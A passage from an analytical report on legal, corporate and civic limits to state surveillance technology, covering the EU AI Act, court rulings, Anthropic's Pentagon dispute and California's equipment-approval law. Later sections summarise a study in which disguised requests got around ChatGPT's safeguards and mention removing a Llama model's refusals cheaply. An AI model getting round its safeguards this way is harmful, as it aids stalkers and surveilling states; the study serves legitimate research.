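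Article 5 also bans software that relies *solely* on a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. A score based only on a man's age, address and debts would be illegal. If police add that his phone was near a burglary, they can argue that the score supports an investigation based on facts, which the Act permits. The ban generally doesn't cover predictions of which streets will have burglaries, because they don't rate individuals.

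The national security exclusion applies only to systems that states use exclusively for that purpose. A camera system that police also use to catch burglars shouldn't qualify. But governments decide what to call a national security matter, and outsiders may never see the records behind that decision.

### Hungary's Pride law

Hungary was the first serious test of the new rule. On 18 March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that depict or promote homosexuality, made attending one a minor offence punishable by a fine, and let police use facial recognition for every minor offence, including jaywalking. Previously they could use it only for minor offences that carried a jail term. The government said it was protecting children. According to EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, which argues that the law is illegal, parliament passed it within 24 hours and without public debate.

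The search uses a national register built from ID cards, passports and driving licences, so most Hungarians are in it. In the standard procedure, which applies to crimes such as murder, two experts must independently agree that a face matches. The check is weaker for minor offences, which would include attending a banned march. The software sends the police the five closest faces, at least four of which are wrong if they belong to five different people, and an officer picks one.

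A European Commission spokesperson said the legality of this under the AI Act would depend on whether the police searched live or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The Act defines a live search as one without "significant delay", and the Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left. The ban applies if police film a marcher at noon and search for her face five minutes later, while she is still marching, but not if they wait until the next morning.

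EDRi argues that the Hungarian law allows live searches because officers at a demonstration can connect directly to the register and nothing requires them to wait. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but EDRi inferred police practice from the legislation and had to ask the police to confirm it.

The other dispute was whether a ban on "law enforcement" uses covers minor offences. EDRi says it does, because European courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label. Otherwise police could scan a crowd for jaywalkers but not for burglars, which would be absurd. If the ban does apply, none of its exceptions could cover the Hungarian law, because attending a march is not a serious crime.

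No court decided either point. Police banned Budapest Pride, but at least 100,000 people marched on 28 June 2025. ECNL, a group that campaigned against the law, puts the number at 200,000 to 300,000 in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* and reports facial recognition vans at the Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs. The authorities said they would not fine participants, but they opened a criminal investigation against Budapest's mayor, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*. Prosecutors later charged him and the organiser in Pécs.

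Prime Minister Viktor Orbán then lost the April 2026 election. Days later, the EU's top court ruled against the 2021 child protection law that the Pride ban was based on. Prosecutors cited that ruling when they dropped the charges against the mayor in June, according to Washington Blade's *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped* (2026), and police allowed that month's march. On 13 October, the new parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the 2021 law's ban on portraying or promoting homosexuality, as Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026) reports.

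The facial recognition powers outlasted the government that created them. Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026) reported in early September that the new government had not changed them, and accounts of the October vote mention no change. An election and a ruling on equality helped the marchers far more than the AI Act did. The Act may have made the police more careful about issuing fines, but there is no evidence that it did.

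### Glukhin and the cardboard protester

The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled on face recognition in a case about a much smaller protest. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging app, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280) for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration using a "quickly assembled" object.

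Russia neither admitted nor denied using face recognition. The judges concluded that it had used it, since they could see no other explanation for how quickly the police had found him. They also noted that Russian law didn't require police to record such searches or tell the person being searched for, so he could hardly have proved it.

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously in *Glukhin v. Russia* that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to freedom of expression and private life. The court accepted that police may use modern technology against crime. But Glukhin had endangered nobody, and the court found that using a tool as intrusive as facial recognition against a peaceful protester could not be necessary in a democratic society. It added that live facial recognition needs the strongest justification.

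The ruling did little for Russians. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, in March 2022, and a Russian law passed that June stopped the authorities from carrying out later judgments. The ruling matters more in the 46 countries that remain members, including Britain and Hungary. Hungary's law also let police use face recognition to identify peaceful demonstrators for a minor offence, so a marcher fined under it would have had a strong case.

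### Bridges and the rules for London's vans

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged live facial recognition in Britain after South Wales Police used it near him in Cardiff, once while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and once at a protest in 2018. He lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The Court of Appeal found that the force's policies left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was also defective. The force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer kept its training data secret.

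Bridges lost on another equally important point, because the court thought the use of the cameras was proportionate and its effect on him very small. South Wales Police therefore had to write better rules but could keep the technology, which it later resumed using.

The Met's rules faced a similar challenge in 2026 from Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system had wrongly matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (High Court of Justice, 2026).

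They argued that the Met's policy still let officers use the cameras across much of London. The High Court disagreed on 21 April. The policy allows only three uses: at places with a lot of crime or where missing people are likely to be, to protect events and important sites, and to find someone whom intelligence places at a particular location. It also sets out who can go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to approve each deployment and consider whether the cameras might put people off a lawful protest. The judges said this was very different from relying on an individual officer's hunch.

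The ruling is limited in scope. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it broke equality law, and Page (2026) warns in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The court refused to consider expert reports on how well the technology works and how much of London it can reach, because neither affects whether the rules are clear. It reviewed only the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson.

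The judges rejected the claim that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*. South Wales Police had scanned perhaps 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments over two years when Bridges brought his case, while the Met scanned 4.6 million in about nine months of 2026. The judges may be right about one person walking past one camera, but a legal test applied to one camera at a time can easily fail to account for this growth. Thompson and Carlo planned to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*).

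Parliament has never passed an act specifically about live facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, on data protection and equality law, and on policies they write themselves. From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a dedicated legal framework. It asked whether police should be able to use the technology only for sufficiently serious crimes, whether someone outside the police should approve some searches, and whether one new body should oversee it all. It also raised the possibility that the framework would cover software that reads behaviour or emotions. A statute could forbid some uses outright, and the Met could not rewrite it as it can its own policy.

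### Location records in the United States

American courts mostly judge these systems under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. If something counts as a search, police usually need a warrant, which a judge grants if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For decades, courts held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company, such as a bank.

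The Supreme Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Police investigating robberies in Michigan and Ohio had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records from phone companies without a warrant. The court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search, because the records gave a detailed picture of his life and nobody can realistically live without a phone. It said it was not ruling on ordinary tools such as security cameras. An appeals court later upheld Carpenter's convictions because police had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

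A federal appeals court extended the reasoning to Baltimore's surveillance aircraft in June 2021. The judges voted eight to seven to reject the city's argument that the pictures showed only blurred dots, since police could still work out who a dot was. They held that police needed a warrant to look through the recordings because the aircraft captured everyone's movements for later use. One dissenting judge objected that the court was taking away a tool from a city with a terrible murder rate and many residents who wanted the planes.

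By then the planes had not flown for almost eight months. The case continued because the police had kept some of the footage. The ruling binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

The latest Supreme Court case began with a robbery in May 2019, when a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which they use to learn from a company which phones were in a certain area at a certain time. Police ordinarily have a suspect before they seek a warrant, but they use a geofence warrant to find one. Google's first response covered 19 accounts, though there was only one robber. Further requests led police to Okello Chatrie.

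On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Police had obtained only two hours of his data, so the decision protects much shorter periods than *Carpenter* did (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026).

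The court did not decide whether such warrants are lawful. It left lower courts to judge whether this one had enough justification and was specific enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. That question is harder because police have no particular reason to suspect most of the people a geofence picks up. Google has moved this location history from its servers onto users' phones, so it can no longer answer requests like the one that police used to find Chatrie, but other companies still hold similar data.

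### Drones and joined records

These rulings leave open what police may do with an ordinary drone. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that officers in a helicopter 400 feet up could look into a man's greenhouse without a warrant, because anyone could have flown there. Chula Vista's drone flew to the quarrelling couple at 392 feet. But in 2001 the court required police to get a warrant before pointing a heat-sensing camera at a house, and many police drones carry such cameras.

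State courts have begun to address aerial surveillance. In 2024, Alaska's supreme court held that the state's constitution requires a warrant to photograph the area around a home from a plane with a zoom lens. The same year, Michigan's supreme court ruled that a township could use drone photographs in a civil zoning dispute over junk on a man's land even if taking them had been illegal, so it did not decide whether they were. If other courts follow Michigan's, cities might be able to use evidence from unlawful drone flights to seek civil penalties, though not in criminal prosecutions.

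Sending a police drone to a single 911 call is probably lawful almost everywhere in the United States. Baltimore's program of filming the whole city every day was unlawful. A fleet that makes 50 short flights a day and stores all the footage in searchable form falls between these two cases, and no court has said how many flights it can make before police need a warrant to search the archive.

The same difficulty arises when police join records from several sources. Suppose that in one week roadside plate readers log a car ten times, a drone films it twice and a shop camera records the driver's face. Together these records may show where she worships and whom she visits, even if no single one reveals much. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts held that four plate readers on two bridges were too few for their use to count as a search, but said, without giving a number, that using enough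 cameras in enough places would count as one.

EU law has a gap here as well. The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act would cover a drone with live facial recognition but doesn't cover plate readers, because number plates aren't biometric data.

Germany's Constitutional Court has dealt with data fusion most directly. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse joined databases, which Hesse did with Palantir's software. The court held that joining records itself intrudes on people's privacy, even if the police collected each one lawfully. The more data the software can use and the more freely it can search, the more serious the danger must be to justify its use. Both laws failed this test, but the court let Hesse keep using its system, with limits, while it rewrote its law. The court's test seems better than counting cameras because it considers what the whole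 system can find out.

### What each remedy can reach

The five steps of enforcement are collecting data, identifying a person, assessing them, deciding and acting. Each legal remedy reaches only some of these.

| Remedy | Example | Steps it reaches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning a use | EU bans on live face recognition and some crime prediction | Identifying or assessing | Filming, and later searches of the film |
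| Requiring a warrant | *Carpenter*, *Chatrie* | Collecting and identifying | What police do with the data afterwards |
| Requiring a clear law | *Bridges*, the German ruling | Any of the five | A clear law that permits too much |
| Deleting data | Results of a live search that an EU judge refuses | Collecting, and any later use | Arrests and fines that have already happened |
| Giving reasons and an appeal | Traffic fines | Assessing, deciding and acting | People who never learn of the decision |

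A ban is the easiest of these limits to check, because nobody has to weigh each case. But EU police who obey the ban on live facial recognition will miss some wanted people whom they could have caught with camera vans like London's.

A warrant requires police to get a judge's approval, but a judge who hears only their side tends to agree. Warrants also don't limit how the state uses data it already holds. The Australian government had lawful access to the tax records behind Robodebt, so a warrant requirement would not have protected the people who got false debts. They needed to see how the software had calculated their debts and to have someone correct them.

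Requiring a clear law is the weakest limit on its own. The Met met the requirement by writing a detailed policy, and Hungary's law plainly allowed police to use face recognition for every minor offence. The requirement is stronger when a court also applies the proportionality test, as in *Glukhin*.

Deletion works best if it happens before anyone finds another use for the data. The Met says it deletes data on unmatched faces immediately, which leaves nothing for a later government to search. An order to delete data years later may miss copies that other agencies have made.

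Reasons and appeals help most when a machine has made a mistake. EU law left a loophole because its restrictions covered only decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's top court narrowed that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to refuse a loan. The case concerned lending rather than policing, but an official who nearly always follows a risk score is in much the same position as the lender.

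An appeal also has to be decided in time to help. The bank customers in Henan needed someone independent who could turn their health codes green before the protest was over.

### Late, secret or ignored

Most of these cases took years. Thompson waited 26 months for a ruling while the Met kept using the cameras. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the robbery. A force can also change its policy while a case is pending, in which case the judges examine rules that didn't apply when the claimant was stopped. Courts can suspend a system until they rule, but they often decline. In 2020, a judge refused to stop Baltimore's planes before their first trial flight.

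Secret systems are even harder to challenge, because people usually have to show that the state used them against them personally. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that anyone was intercepting their messages. The European Court of Human Rights has been less strict. In 2015 it let a Russian editor challenge a phone-tapping system without proof that his own phone had been tapped, because Russian law gave him no effective way to find out.

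Even a quick and public ruling works only if the authorities follow it. Russia ignored *Glukhin*. In Hungary in June 2025, according to Human Rights Watch, the organisers of an LGBT event twice won Supreme Court rulings against police bans, and the police banned it a third time. The European Commission can take a member state to court for breaking the AI Act, and campaigners asked it to take Hungary to court. A year later, ECNL found that Hungary's facial recognition law remained unchallenged.

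A change of government can make people less inclined to repeal such a law. Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told the forum covered by Qubit that many Hungarians trust their new government, and that it is easy for people to judge a surveillance power by how they expect the current government to use it. He wants parliament to repeal the 2025 facial recognition powers as quickly as it passed them.

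## Can suppliers, councils and residents stop a government from using these systems?

Private companies build most of these systems, and city councils pay for many of them, so either can refuse without waiting for a court. The biggest test of a company's refusal came in early 2026, when Anthropic would not let the American military use its AI model Claude for two purposes.

### What Anthropic refused

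Anthropic already had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports. But it ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

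In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as that month's capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Defence officials then began to ask whether they could rely on Claude during operations. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lawfare reports that Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to cooperate.

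On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI said its deal also excluded mass domestic surveillance, although it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. In March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it for Pentagon work.

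### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. MeriTalk reports that she also saw a contradiction in the government's case. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

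Lin's ruling didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude. It also left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*).

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute in this case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" how the product works. The statute in the California case covers only an "adversary", so the majority could rule against Anthropic without contradicting Lin.

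The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating it. The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought its motive irrelevant. They also rejected the retaliation claim. According to PJ Media, they concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused the contract terms, not because it had campaigned for AI safety. Henderson replied that words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress meant deliberate subversion, not limits that a manufacturer openly builds into its own product.

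Henderson's reading seems better. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. The defence secretary must still find that the risk is significant and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the judges were reluctant to question his judgment on either point.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

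### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove politicians, but Amodei is unelected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects that commanders can't plan properly if the supplier of a vital AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders had some reason to worry, since the appeal record describes Claude refusing requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The Pentagon also said that it wanted neither of the disputed uses, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal.

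Anthropic's best reply is that the law permits more than most people would expect. Amodei pointed out in February that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The *Chatrie* ruling dealt with data that police had demanded from Google, so it doesn't clearly stop agencies from buying such records. Anthropic also argues that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose weapons targets without human involvement. A manufacturer is well placed to judge that, and the Pentagon would have had reason to listen even if it disliked the rest of Anthropic's position.

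The Pentagon shouldn't have to plan operations around software with limits it rejects, but it could have solved that problem by ending its contract with Anthropic. Barring other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work is much harder to justify. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials who served under presidents of both parties warn that developers will avoid building in safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

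Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic's refusal hasn't kept AI from the Pentagon. A senior official said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, with little disruption. In 2019, Google itself left Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its staff protested, but the programme continued without it (Hussain, 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*).

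Suppliers can stop a government only if every capable one refuses. Suppose five companies could do a job and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the government finds a willing supplier about two times out of three. Competition makes a unanimous refusal less likely, because each refusal leaves more money for whoever accepts. Still, Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to the terms of a military AI contract, which would otherwise have received little.

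### Axon's stun drone

In 2022 the AI ethics board that advised Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, voted eight to four against a small police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop stun drones, guided by a network of live cameras, to stop school shootings.

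Smith had a serious argument for using drones, since armed police at Uvalde waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman, and a drone operator would have had no reason to fear for his own life. The board had rejected a much smaller plan and had no chance to assess this one. Nine of its 12 members resigned within days, objecting to the plan's constant surveillance as well as the weapon, and Axon paused the project.

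The board could only give advice, so its members' main power was to embarrass the company by resigning, which they could do only once. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council and has since expanded its drone business, working with Skydio on drones that respond to emergency calls. In 2019 Axon had followed the old board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras, but a company can drop a limit it sets for itself. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that use face recognition to look for about 7,000 people on a watchlist. Axon described this as early research outside the United States, and better software may have resolved some of the board's original concerns about accuracy.

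### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers can also build limits into the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the person in charge orders otherwise. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would loyally break the law for whoever controls them, without the fear of prison that may make a human henchman hesitate. They argue that governments in particular should not give AI agents powerful jobs unless the agents follow the law. That requirement would replace some of the protection the public now gets from soldiers and officers who refuse unlawful orders.

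The proposal would also suit the Pentagon in principle, because an agent that carries out every lawful order and refuses every unlawful one is compatible with "all lawful uses". The difficulty is deciding which orders are lawful. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's conduct, but an AI agent guarding the Assembly would have had to decide within minutes. An army could hardly use an agent that refused whenever it was unsure, but if the agent obeyed whenever it was unsure, a president would need only a plausible legal excuse to have an unlawful order carried out.

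The agent would also enforce bad laws. Hungary's parliament had authorised police to use face recognition for minor offences, so an agent that followed Hungarian statutes might have identified Pride marchers. It might have refused if it also applied European human rights law, but its designers would then have had to decide which law prevails.

In the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might stop Claude from doing things the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. If the department's own view of its authority counts for that much, it could also object to a model trained to refuse only unlawful orders, because the model might refuse orders the department considers lawful.

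### Does ChatGPT refuse to help?

Refusals are also unreliable in ordinary chatbots. For the ChatGPT study, published in October 2026, Hussain wrote 110 requests covering seven kinds of surveillance-related work, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing code, and spreading disinformation or censoring people. Half were plain requests that an ordinary user might type, and the rest were worded to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The tests ran on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, and a person reviewed every answer.

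ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 per cent) and with a larger share of the others. Some responses contained a refusal followed by detailed instructions or working code. Its responses rarely mentioned its rules or suggested an alternative that would better protect people's privacy.

Hussain developed the requests by trying them out on ChatGPT and warns that the rates describe only this set, so they don't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The plain and disguised requests also concerned different tasks, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure how much the disguise helped. Some of the tasks have ordinary uses. A museum might want several cameras that recognise faces, and a chatbot can't verify whether a request comes from a museum or the secret police. A paragraph of advice is also much less than a working system, and it adds little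 for a state that already employs engineers. The result is more worrying where small police forces and private stalkers are concerned, because they don't have engineers of their own.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least watch for misuse and close accounts. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool's developers said it looked for human rights demonstrations and sent reports to the Chinese authorities.

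But OpenAI thought the tool itself probably ran on a version of Llama, a model made by Meta. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own machines. Meta couldn't see what people were doing with their copies or cut them off. Users can also retrain such a model to stop refusing requests. In 2023, researchers removed nearly all refusals from a version of Llama for less than $200. The Chinese police bureaus that announced they were using DeepSeek could also run it themselves, because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

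Open weights let small companies use models cheaply and let outside researchers examine them. But a government that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to supply can download an open model instead, so it loses only the difference in capability between that company's best model and the best open one. That difference may not matter much for reading tip-offs, translating messages or summarising files.

### California's approval law

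Councils have a simpler power than AI companies, because police usually need public money to buy equipment. California's AB 481, passed in 2021, also requires police departments to ask permission for what it calls military equipment, which includes drones of any kind, armoured vehicles and tear gas.

Under AB 481, a police department must publish a draft policy at least 30 days before a public hearing on the equipment. The city council then votes, or the county board for a sheriff. It may approve the equipment only if it finds that:

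- no reasonable alternative would protect officers and civilians as well;
- the policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety and civil liberties;
- the equipment is reasonably cost-effective compared with the alternatives.

The department must then report every year on how it used the equipment, what it cost and what complaints it received, and the council must vote on whether to renew its approval. The law also covers donated equipment. That matters in San Francisco, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen gave the police $9.4 million for drones and other surveillance systems, according to CalMatters.

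The requirement to compare alternatives resembles the necessity part of the proportionality test, and a council that took this requirement seriously would need evidence. But no independent body checks the council's findings unless somebody sues. Most council members aren't experts, and much of what they hear about a drone's benefits comes from the police who want it and the company selling it.

AB 481 has changed at least one important decision. In November 2022 San Francisco's police published a policy that they might never have had to write down without the law. It would have let them use ground robots to kill suspects in extreme cases, for example with an explosive charge. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. A week later, after residents protested and newspapers around the world covered the story, the board reversed itself and sent the question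 back to a committee.

### Drones over San Francisco and Sonoma

San Francisco's police had less trouble with surveillance drones. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which loosened limits on police drones and cameras. In October 2026 the department asked the police commission to approve a drone policy that covered emergency calls, investigations, training and "community outreach". The draft banned random surveillance and the tracking of political activity, and said footage could be stored for no more than 30 days unless it was needed for an investigation.

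Opponents packed the meeting. One urged the commissioners to cancel the department's contract with Skydio, or at least to require a warrant. The president of Stop Crime SF urged them to give officers every responsible advantage. The commission sent the policy to negotiations with the police union without adding a warrant requirement. A blanket requirement would have gone too far, since an officer can't wait for a judge during a break-in, but the commissioners could have required a warrant for filming private homes and gardens when there is no emergency.

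Other Californian councils have approved drones. Santa Ana agreed to spend $682,900 on a first-responder programme with Skydio. Stockton added $3.15 million to its contract with Flock Safety, partly to connect six drones to its 120 plate-reading cameras.

Residents of Sonoma County won much stronger limits through a lawsuit. In 2019 the county began using drones to look for breaches of its property rules. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that inspectors had searched over private homes and gardens hundreds of times without warrants or a published policy. AB 481 probably couldn't have prevented this, because it covers police, sheriffs, prosecutors and probation departments but not building inspectors. The ACLU's Northern California branch sued in 2025, and the county settled in September 2026. It agreed to get a warrant or the owner's consent before using a drone to inspect residential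 property, to limit how long it keeps data, and to tell residents if it has filmed their property from the air.

The settlement goes further than the policy the San Francisco commission approved, although the two cases aren't quite comparable, because responding to a robbery, unlike inspecting a badly built shed, can't wait for a warrant. Residents also put up with the Sonoma flights for six years before anyone sued.

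### Cancelled camera contracts

Outside the drone programmes, some cities have got rid of surveillance equipment. Most of these decisions concerned Flock's plate readers and followed reports in 2025 that federal immigration officers were getting data from local police cameras. Austin, Texas, let its contract end that June. In August the Chicago suburb of Evanston cancelled its contract after the state of Illinois found that Flock had given a federal border agency access to Illinois data. Flock took down most of the cameras and then put them back up, so the city ordered the company to remove them again and covered them in the meantime. Santa Cruz, California, ended its contract in January 2026.

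These votes changed what the police in those cities could do. The councils could cite a specific breach of trust, and ending a contract saves money, whereas refusing a new drone means turning down a promised benefit. But cancelling also deprives detectives of plate readers, which help them find stolen cars and suspects.

Denver's council had less success. In May 2025 it unanimously rejected a two-year extension of the city's contract for Flock cameras. The mayor's office then extended the contract for $498,500, just below the $500,000 at which the council has to vote, and later extended it again at no cost. The cameras stayed on, but the council's opposition did lead the administration to tighten the rules on sharing data with other agencies.

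None of the Californian drone votes that CalMatters describes ended a programme. The San Francisco vote mostly confirmed what the police wanted, and the few limits were already in the police's draft. The police may have included those limits because they knew they would have to defend the policy in public, in which case the law influenced the policy before anyone voted. A rejected draft would be better evidence of the law's influence, but police have little reason to publish one they expect to be voted down.

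Even a council that cancels all its contracts controls only its own equipment. A driver who leaves Evanston may pass another suburb's plate reader within minutes, and shops and housing associations can buy Flock cameras without asking any council. Denver residents have no vote over the cameras in a supermarket car park, although they can vote out their mayor.
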